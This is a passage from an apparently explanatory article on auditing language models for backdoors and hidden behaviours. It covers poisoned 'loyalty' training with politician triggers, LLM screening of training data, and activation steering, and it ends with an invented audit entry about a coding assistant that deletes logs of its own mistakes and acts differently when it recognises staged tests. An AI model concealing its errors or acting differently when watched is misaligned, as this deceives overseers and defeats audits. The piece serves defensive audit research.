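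An auditor with a list of candidates can easily calculate how many audits to run. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of possible politician and triggering condition. With 50 politicians, 40 conditions and 20 audits for each combination, that is 40,000 audits. The auditor also needs controls, because untrained models can give loyal-looking answers too. When the auditor knew both the politician and the condition, the smallest untrained model gave such answers in 70% of audits, compared with 40% for the version trained to be loyal.

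Access to the training data can shorten the list. Lamerton and Roger asked a language model to rate how worrying 100 random training conversations were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the top rating were poisoned examples. When 3.125% was poisoned, 1 of the 3 top-rated conversations was, which is still enough to show an auditor where to look. They caution that attackers could write training data that looks innocent.

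### Changing internal states directly

An auditor can change a model's activations and watch the result instead of finding an input that makes the model behave badly. Anthropic did this when it suppressed its models' recognition of tests. The method takes little computation once the auditor has a suitable direction. In AuditBench, one such tool steered the target model using the difference between its activations on prompts that tend to elicit confessions and on ordinary prompts. The tool beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

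Steering can create the behavior it appears to reveal. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, and investigators wasted effort on these false leads, so honesty steering ranked last among the tools. An auditor should treat a result from steering as a lead and try to reproduce it in the unaltered model. The lead stays unconfirmed if nobody can find an input that produces the behavior, so this method is weakest when the trigger is so arbitrary that searching for it is hopeless.

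No effect is also weak evidence. The auditor may have changed the wrong direction, or changed one feature when the behaviour needs two.

### A specimen report entry

Auditors still need to state what they tested whichever remedy they use, so an audit report could include an entry like the following for each feature. The figures are invented and describe the coding assistant's feature that is active when the log records one of the assistant's own mistakes. Here p is the share of contexts in which activating the feature makes deletion more likely.

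| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Feature | A direction in the residual stream at layer 20, active when the log records the assistant's own mistake |
| Source of the feature | 200,000 ordinary coding conversations, none with a reason to delete a log |
| Target | Probability that the assistant's next command deletes the log |
| Intervention | The feature set to its usual active value, then to zero, with everything else unchanged |
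| Contexts tested | 15,000 prompts drawn at random from 40 staged scenarios; none from real use |
| Aggregate used | The largest increase in any single context, with the average for comparison |
| Result | Activating the feature lowered the probability by 8 percentage points in every context |
| Untested assumption | The feature shares a cell with another that also lowers deletion by 8 points |
| Largest p not excluded, staged scenarios | 0.0002 |
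| Largest p not excluded, real use | 1 |

The entry gives the largest increase because an average could hide a rare reversal. It gives two values of p because the tests provide strong evidence about the staged scenarios but, without a measure of coverage, none about real use. In the invented example, the assistant recognises every staged prompt, and the feature makes deletion more likely in 95% of real use. The entry is still correct, but a one-line summary that the feature restrains deletion would be wrong.

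Another million staged prompts would leave the figure in the last row at 1. Testing the feature in 300 randomly chosen real conversations, under conditions that the assistant can't distinguish from normal use, would either reveal the reversal or lower the figure to 0.01.
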